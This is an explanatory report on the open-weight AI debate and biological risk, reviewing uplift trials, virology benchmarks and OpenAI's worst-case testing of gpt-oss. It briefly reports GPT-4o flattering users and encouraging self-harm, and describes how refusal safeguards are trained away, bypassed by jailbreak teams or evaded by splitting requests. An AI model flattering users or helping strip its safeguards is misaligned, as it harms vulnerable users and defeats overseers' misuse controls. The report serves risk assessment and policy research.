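# Why AI openness advocates and biosecurity researchers reach opposite conclusions from the same facts

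## The two communities and the question that divides them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of them. People can use a closed model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its developer's service. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off users.

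Since 2023, governments have been asking whether developers should remain free to publish the weights of their strongest models. One worry is that a released model might help somebody make a biological weapon. Openness advocates, who include developers, companies, scholars and civil-society groups, generally urge governments to keep allowing open release. Biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents, often ask for limits on the most capable models. Both groups cite the same experiments and history of attacks.

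### What a release changes

An "open weights" release includes less than an "open source" one. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *Open Language Models*, reserved "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, and few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's usual definition requires. The biological argument concerns only the weights, because anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run a model and change it.

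Hardware is an obstacle to running the largest models, though small ones run on a personal device. This obstacle shrinks quickly. In *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, the AI measurement group Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems a year or less after those systems appear.

The dispute centers on two properties of released weights: users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Neither is in much doubt, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, mentions both.

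Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. The filters and account checks are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that enough further training can strip the safeguards from any model, and that defenders can only hope to make this onerous. Thousands of open text models with their safeguards trained away already circulate. Safeguards on closed models fail too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attacks on safeguards still succeed fairly often, though the success rate is falling. But the company running a closed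 model can notice an attack and fix the weakness.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how releasing weights affects recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the files but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

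People want open models because of the same two properties. Someone who can modify a model can fit it to a language or crop that no company serves. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Someone who runs a model at home need not send private data to anyone. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, as outside safety researchers did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. And because nobody can recall a released model, no company can take it away from people who depend on it.

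### Chatbots and biological design tools

Two kinds of AI raise biosecurity concerns. A chatbot such as ChatGPT might help a novice with a threat that experts already understand. A biological design tool, an AI model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design biological molecules, might help an expert make something new. Sandbrink (2023) coined the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and distinguished chatbots, which widen access to existing capabilities, from design tools, which increase the maximum harm anyone could do.

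Sandbrink argues that chatbots combine scattered sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner would not have known to ask about. They could also help when an experiment fails. One of Sandbrink's concerns about design tools is that they could help people evade safety checks. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence, a practice known as nucleic acid synthesis screening. Many of those checks compare the sequence with known threats, so they might miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. Sandbrink also expected the two kinds of tool to merge, with chatbots operating design tools for novices. In 2023 Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative, and experiments since then have mostly concerned chatbots.

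Biological design tools can also be far cheaper to train than large language models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structure, would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices, compared with press estimates of about $63 million for GPT-4. RoseTTAFold used less than 0.5% of the computing power at which a 2023 US executive order required developers of biological models to report to the government. Universities and start-ups in many countries routinely build and publish such tools. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the think tank BISI, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

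Governments are deciding whether a handful of companies may openly release chatbots that they could keep closed. Restricting design tools would instead mean asking thousands of academic scientists to limit access to tools that have always been open.

### The terms of the argument

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, so measuring it requires a comparison group. In a 2023 exercise, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic threats for an hour. Sandbrink pointed out that no other students had been given the same hour with a search engine.

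*Marginal risk* is the risk that open release adds to the risk already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools. *Absolute risk* is the total risk from all sources once a model is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined novice has a 2 in 1,000 chance of success with today's tools and a 3 in 1,000 chance once a new open model is released. The marginal risk is 1 in 1,000 and the absolute risk is 3 in 1,000.

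A *base rate* is how often an event has happened, used as a starting estimate of how likely it is. As of 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone trying to make a weapon with a biological design tool. That gives a base rate of zero over very few years.

*Tacit knowledge* is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Sandbrink, following earlier scholars, divides it into three kinds. The first is manual skill, such as steady use of a pipette, and a chatbot will do little to teach that. The second is small adjustments that nobody bothered to write down, and the third is knowledge that comes from combining several specialties. A good chatbot could supply much of the second and third. How far tacit knowledge protects the public therefore depends on which kind was stopping people from doing harm, and that is still an open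 question.

### Where each community comes from

Openness advocates draw on two older traditions, free software and open science. Free software dates from 1983, when the programmer Richard Stallman began the GNU project on the principle that people who use a program should be free to study, change and share it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, came out of the same tradition in 1998, and Krikorian explains its purpose by saying that "one company tried to own the front door to the web". In open science, researchers publish their methods so that others can check them. Moulange and colleagues, who write about misuse, still call free access to code and data "the engine of modern science".

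The AI organisations came later. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers trying to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. Hugging Face runs the site where most developers share and download open models. Meta was the movement's biggest supporter in 2024. That July it released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open release good for developers, Meta and the world. Meta has since moved away from that position. Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through the company's service, although Lambert was still counting the Muse family among open-weight models that October.

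Biosecurity research grew out of biodefence, the effort to protect populations against germ weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began in 1998 under D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox. The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. SecureBio, a newer organization co-founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, tests AI models on virology.

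A second group came to the question from biology. In 2011, two laboratories made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. The board reversed itself a few months later. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some such experiments, and in 2017 it resumed under a new review process. Scientists still disagree about what those rules should cover. People involved in that debate had already spent years considering whether to publish information that can't be withdrawn when they were first asked about releasing model weights.

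### People who fit both camps or neither

Companies do not divide neatly into the two camps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open ones, but OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

Individuals are even harder to sort into the two communities. The Casper paper's 22 authors include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which warns of catastrophic AI risk; and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, whose work on marginal risk openness advocates often cite, alongside Richard Moulange and Nicole Wheeler, who work on the misuse of biology.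 EleutherAI worked with the UK institute on keeping dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so that removing the model's refusals would expose less of that knowledge.

Shared authorship is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Casper and colleagues covered only technical safeguards and left out governance, so they did not have to address whether to release models.

Others reject the choice between "open" and "closed." *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, does so outright. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can strip guardrails and that developers cannot recall a released model, but argues that the United States should fund safer open models because a ban would leave the field to China.

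### Where things stood in late 2026

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the leading open model on 3 December, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skill at six to seven months. These figures don't measure biological skill, and companies may hold stronger models that they have not released. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and declined a ban on open weights by September. An American ban would have applied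 to Amazon but would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing its models.

### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the two communities disagree about how often misuse happens. Biological attacks have been rare, and many attempts failed. An openness advocate can treat that record as a forecast, while a biosecurity researcher can reply that a short record is a poor guide to a rare event with enormous consequences. If this explains the disagreement, the two sides should give different forecasts, and better evidence should bring their forecasts closer together.

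They may instead trust different institutions. Closed weights leave the decisions to a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Managed access, which gives a tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, needs a body to do the checking. Biosecurity researchers are used to licensed laboratories and review boards, while Mozilla's founders created it because they did not want a gatekeeper. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about who should control access, and another experiment would not resolve that disagreement.

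Another possible explanation is that each side reasons from a different past technology. Krikorian, looking back at the browser wars, writes that "the same play is running again, one layer up". Someone who has spent a career studying pathogens might compare model weights to those instead. Sharing a program widely helps people find its faults, but more copies of a pathogen mean more places from which it can escape. Much then depends on whether model weights are more like a program or a pathogen.

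Finally, the two sides may differ over who bears the burden of proof for changing the default, whether that default is release or restriction. After a public consultation in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the evidence could not establish either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. Readers who accept all of the report's findings can still favor publishing if they require proof of harm before a restriction, or waiting if they require proof of safety before a release.

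## Experiments that measure whether AI helps people with biological tasks

When the US government opened its consultation on open weights in early 2024, researchers had published two controlled experiments on whether chatbots help people prepare a biological attack. Both appeared that January, and OpenAI, which ran one of them, knew of no others. Researchers in such experiments measure uplift by giving some people a chatbot and the internet, giving the rest only the internet, and setting everyone the same task.

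Larger experiments followed in 2025 and 2026. People with chatbots did much better at answering biology questions and writing plans. In the one large laboratory trial, they did slightly better at most, and too few people finished the work to determine the size of any benefit.

### Attack planning with the chatbots of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers posed as attackers, each working on one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, labelled LLM A or LLM B. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write its plan. Eight experts, four in biology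 and four in security, scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was a geometric mean, the square root of the biology score times the security score, which penalises a plan that is strong on one and very weak on the other more than an ordinary average would.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that probability is below 5%. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have left the average plan well short of 7, where the "satisfactory" band began, and no team reached that band.

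Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two had no real experience of biology or chatbots, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans. The third team specialised in getting past chatbots' refusals and produced the best plan, which scored 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. The score is also slightly inflated, because the team started late and its plan skipped the judges' joint discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Team members' skill seems to have mattered more than access to a chatbot, and with so few teams, differences in skill alone could have hidden a modest effect of the chatbot.

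Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its teams lost time checking its answers and scored lower than the teams with LLM A. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what chatbots could help with as of summer 2023, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

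### GPT-4 and the quarrel over a footnote

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with fifty biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological threat. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

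OpenAI compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the questions. Only accuracy and completeness improved with GPT-4. Experts who used it gained 0.88 points out of 10 in accuracy and 0.82 in completeness, while students gained 0.25 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not save time. Some of the gain in completeness may come from chatbots writing at length, while people working without one often leave out details they found. OpenAI described the overall effect as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

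The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain might therefore come from their training or from the model's lack of refusals, and this design cannot separate the two.

The argument was about statistical significance. A researcher who runs many tests will get some significant results by chance, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five questions and two kinds of participant make fifty comparisons, and correcting for all fifty would require a p-value below 0.001. None of the differences met the corrected threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that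 measure, without the correction.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction suits a researcher searching through dozens of unrelated comparisons, whereas OpenAI had a single obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that groups of 25 are small and that a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there is no effect. Experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five tasks, which he likened to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, which OpenAI had set as its level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus wrote that one successful expert may be enough in this field.

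Marcus is right about the correction, at least for the main question, but his supporting numbers are weaker. The same fifty experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the 25 people with GPT-4 happened to be slightly more able, they would tend to score higher on every task. And even if GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five high-scoring experts would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance. The experts' gain in accuracy is probably real, but the count of high scorers adds very little evidence for it.

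Some people who replied to Marcus did not discuss the statistics. One reader was unsurprised that experts gained more than students, since a user needs some understanding to benefit from what a chatbot writes. Others said that searching the literature was never the obstacle, because an attacker still needs a laboratory, supplies and skill. OpenAI had argued something similar. Its staff found dangerous information online more easily than they had expected, and they reasoned that since attacks are rare, something else must be holding people back. They also conceded to critics like Marcus that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, while in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a real danger may do far more harm.

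### Company trials since 2025

By 2025 Anthropic was running trials like RAND's on its own models and reporting them in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe their tests. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

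The average score was 25% for the internet group, 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, and 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Each average had a margin of 11 to 13 points either way. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the internet group's to get an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

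Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but so close that Anthropic would not rule out danger, and it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. The trial had so few participants that this small gap meant little. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have been an uplift of more than three times.

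Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's null result, on the grounds that models had improved greatly since 2023. Participants in both studies worked on similar plans, but Anthropic's participants met no refusals from the model, which could explain part of the change in results.

Few other developers were running such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. The companies without one include Meta and DeepSeek, which had both published the weights of strong models.

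OpenAI chose to be cautious without waiting for a significant result. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk class for biology. In a post on its plans for biology, OpenAI said it would not "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards.

Anthropic's later trials tested biologists instead of novices. In April 2026, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders counted critical failures, errors that would each have ruined the procedure, out of a possible 18. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the ten using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those from the six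 people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average stayed well above 1.8 failures, the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable capability. Working alone with extra software tools, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0.

Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the people who later used its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic noted that the earlier group had four days to fit in the 16 hours and the later group had three. Either the extra day or chance caused this difference, which is about half the gain credited to Mythos Preview.

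Anthropic also gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and asked them to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Because all ten had the model, the exercise tested how good the plans were, and the graders had to estimate how much the model had helped without a comparison group.

Anthropic now assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR, whose reviewers examined the company's case for releasing Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests now measure whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers asked for more trials with human participants.

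### Novices at a computer

The largest gains come from tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex laboratory work. The researchers ran it for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using chatbots and using only the internet, so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long computing task, either with chatbots or without.

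Across eight sets of tasks, people with chatbots were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people without them. Zhang and colleagues report the gain as 4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with a chatbot divided by the odds without one. The share of right answers rose a little more than threefold.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of hard troubleshooting questions, novices with chatbots scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and expert virologists 22%. Novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had no chatbot and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the two groups did not work under the same conditions. The results on written questions also have a sample size of ten, regardless of how many questions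 each person answered.

Chatbots alone often did even better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 61% alone and novices using them scored 42%. Most participants with chatbots tried to verify what the models told them, and about half voiced uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the chatbot tended to do better. Nearly 90% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

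Chatbots brought no gain in one of the eight sets, a long virology design task for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. The chatbot group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Participants no longer had to find the right source, which may be where chatbots had helped most in the other sets. But the result is a weak basis for any explanation, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused the task.

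### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suspect that tacit knowledge might be a lower barrier than many people had assumed. The same year, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

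Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They all had safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots beforehand, but nobody taught them laboratory technique. Together, the five tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three central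 tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the work began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three as their main outcome. The people judging the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the central tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76.

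The other measures slightly favor the chatbot group. In that group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 80% against 63% (p = 0.025). This second result is one of several tests and covers only a subset of participants, so it is open to the same objection about multiple comparisons that OpenAI was guarding against in 2024. Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step.

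Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible effect size. Their best estimate was that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the model gave an 86% probability that chatbots help at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

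### How large an effect the laboratory trial could have missed

Only nine of the 153 people finished the central tasks. If chatbots had doubled the success rate, with ten people finishing in the chatbot group and five in the internet group, the test that Hong and colleagues used would have given a p-value of about 0.14, and they would have reported no significant difference. With five successes in the internet group, the chatbot group needed thirteen to get below 0.05. That is 17% of its 77 members, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

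Statisticians call this weakness low power. Power is the probability that a study will return a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues calculated theirs from the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. If chatbots doubled the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If chatbots tripled the odds, the chance would be 73%.

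The researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would finish, and at those rates 75 people per group would have been plenty. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than any of them expected. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 250 people per group, each in a laboratory for eight weeks. RAND's experiment, with twelve teams, was also too small to reliably detect a shift of a point or less on the nine-point scale.

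The laboratory trial's finding of "no significant difference" is consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chances of success on a typical task to a quarter, multiplying them by 2.6, or anything in between. It rules out a tenfold gain with fair confidence. The upper limit of 2.6 is also below the roughly threefold gain in right answers that Zhang and colleagues found in on-screen tests, so low statistical power alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree.

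### Why the gains shrank at the bench

Better AI does not explain the difference, because both studies used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

On a computer-based task, a participant can submit whatever the chatbot wrote. In a lab, a novice still has to carry out the chatbot's instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Zhang's participants also started from questions that experts had written in expert terms, while Hong's received only a goal and had to work out what to ask. Those who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and about 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although someone puzzled by a dish of cells might well want to.

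Wrong answers also matter more in a laboratory than on a quiz, where each one loses a single mark. For the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had no easy way to tell. The chatbot group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but it asked for the right ones no more often.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource they had, above any single chatbot. Watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into text, and the group without chatbots could watch as much as it liked. Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the group without chatbots grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

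A lack of manual skill does not fully explain the results. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because it depends on technique that people normally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which chatbots gave the clearest help. Most people failed at DNA assembly, which depends much more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the chatbots failed to supply the information they needed. Sandbrink's division of tacit knowledge predicts that a chatbot will help least with manual skill. In this trial, the chatbots did worst at something that a better model could get right, so the gain from using them may not stay as small as it was in 2025. Hong and colleagues note that AI systems specialised for biology have since cut errors in sequence analysis.

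### What these designs leave out

The people and tools in these experiments differ from those in the case that worries biosecurity researchers. Some of these differences tend to produce overestimates of how much AI would help in that case, and others tend to produce underestimates.

| Study | Time per person | AI models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours | Two chatbots from 2023 | On |
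| OpenAI | Up to 5 hours | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 trial | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Leading models of mid-2025 | On |
| Hong and colleagues | Up to 156 hours | Leading models of mid-2025 | Biology filters off |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview trial | 16 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Off for Mythos Preview |

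None of the participants wanted to hurt anyone. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and OpenAI ran criminal background checks on its volunteers. A determined person would study at night, which Hong's rules forbade, and would keep going after eight weeks. That person would also have to find a laboratory and buy supplies without attracting attention, whereas Hong's trial provided both. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them, so nobody in the trial showed that they could build a virus from start to finish.

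Only the RAND study tested teams. Team members could split the work and catch one another's mistakes, and the study's results suggest that a team's makeup would matter a great deal. A biologist on the team might help more than any chatbot available in 2023. The laboratory trial barred participants from asking anyone for help, which made the effect of AI easier to isolate but made the trial less like a real conspiracy.

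The newest system that participants in Hong's trial could use came out in August 2025. By late 2026, anyone could download an open-weight model stronger overall than those in the trial. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Every one of these trials that had a control group compared chatbots with the internet. That measures the uplift from having a chatbot at all, but the argument over open weights depends on the marginal risk of open release. To measure that, researchers would have to give comparable people the same task, some with a guarded closed model and some with an unguarded model. OpenAI tested both kinds of GPT-4, but it gave the guarded version to students and the unguarded one to experts. RAND's study comes nearest, because LLM A refused much more than LLM B. The teams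 using LLM B did slightly worse, but with four teams on each chatbot, that could easily be chance.

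## Tests of the models themselves and of their safeguards

Trials with people are so slow that newer models can come out before the results do. A developer deciding whether to release a model relies mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, which a model can work through in hours. Benchmarks also let researchers compare an open model stripped of its safeguards with a closed model on the same tasks, which the trials have not done. OpenAI made that comparison in August 2025 and found little difference.

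### What a biology benchmark measures

Most biology benchmarks consist of written questions. Some test facts, while in others the model has to work out from a description why an experiment failed. Because a question about building a weapon might itself teach an attacker something, most questions cover legitimate laboratory work that an attacker would also need to understand. A high score means that the model knows things an attacker could use, but it does not show whether the model would help an attacker or whether the attacker could carry out the advice.

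A model can score well above chance on some multiple-choice tests without knowing the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used public set of four-option questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Claims that a model "beats experts" depend on how the testers define an expert score. OpenAI used two definitions for its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. A biologist who did better than 80% of those tested scored 63%, while taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of its tests on its two open-weight models, reports that every model tested scored above 63% and none above 80%.

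The same models did worse on a test that OpenAI built from unpublished procedures. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced errors for the models to diagnose. Every model scored below a strong expert's 36.4%. The models may have relied on published text in the other tests, but the format could also explain the gap, because this test required short written answers, which are harder than multiple choice.

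Experts also write the questions in their own terms, which gives the model help that Hong's novices lacked. Benchmarks can also miss dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that developers who test chatbots and biological design tools separately may overlook what an AI agent could do by using the tools itself.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

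Both communities cite SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, more than any other benchmark. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with photographs, and other specialists reviewed them. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. A random guess succeeds about one time in sixteen with four statements, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

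SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22%, but experts had averaged 40% on an earlier version of the question set, so the score depends heavily on which questions are included. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest closed models, scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

Open models have since reached that level. In November, Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, ran 13 open-weight models on a revised version of the test for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Reflection AI's Beam 52%, and experts 21.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with o3's, because Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279. On a separate SecureBio test about work with human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared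 with an expert reference score of 31%.

Anyone can now download a model that answers these questions far better than most virologists do. That does not make the model a substitute for a virologist, who can look at the experiment and repeat a step. Zhang's novices also often did worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests the published version, which an attacker can change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they therefore trained a private copy to stop refusing, then trained it further to do as well as it could on biology tasks while using a web browser. They assumed an attacker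 who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

They compared this copy with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The o3 version represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts.

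On long-form questions about making a biological threat, the public version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the expert score of about 20%. Much of the gain came from removing the refusals, so the public version already contained much of the knowledge. The retrained copy remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

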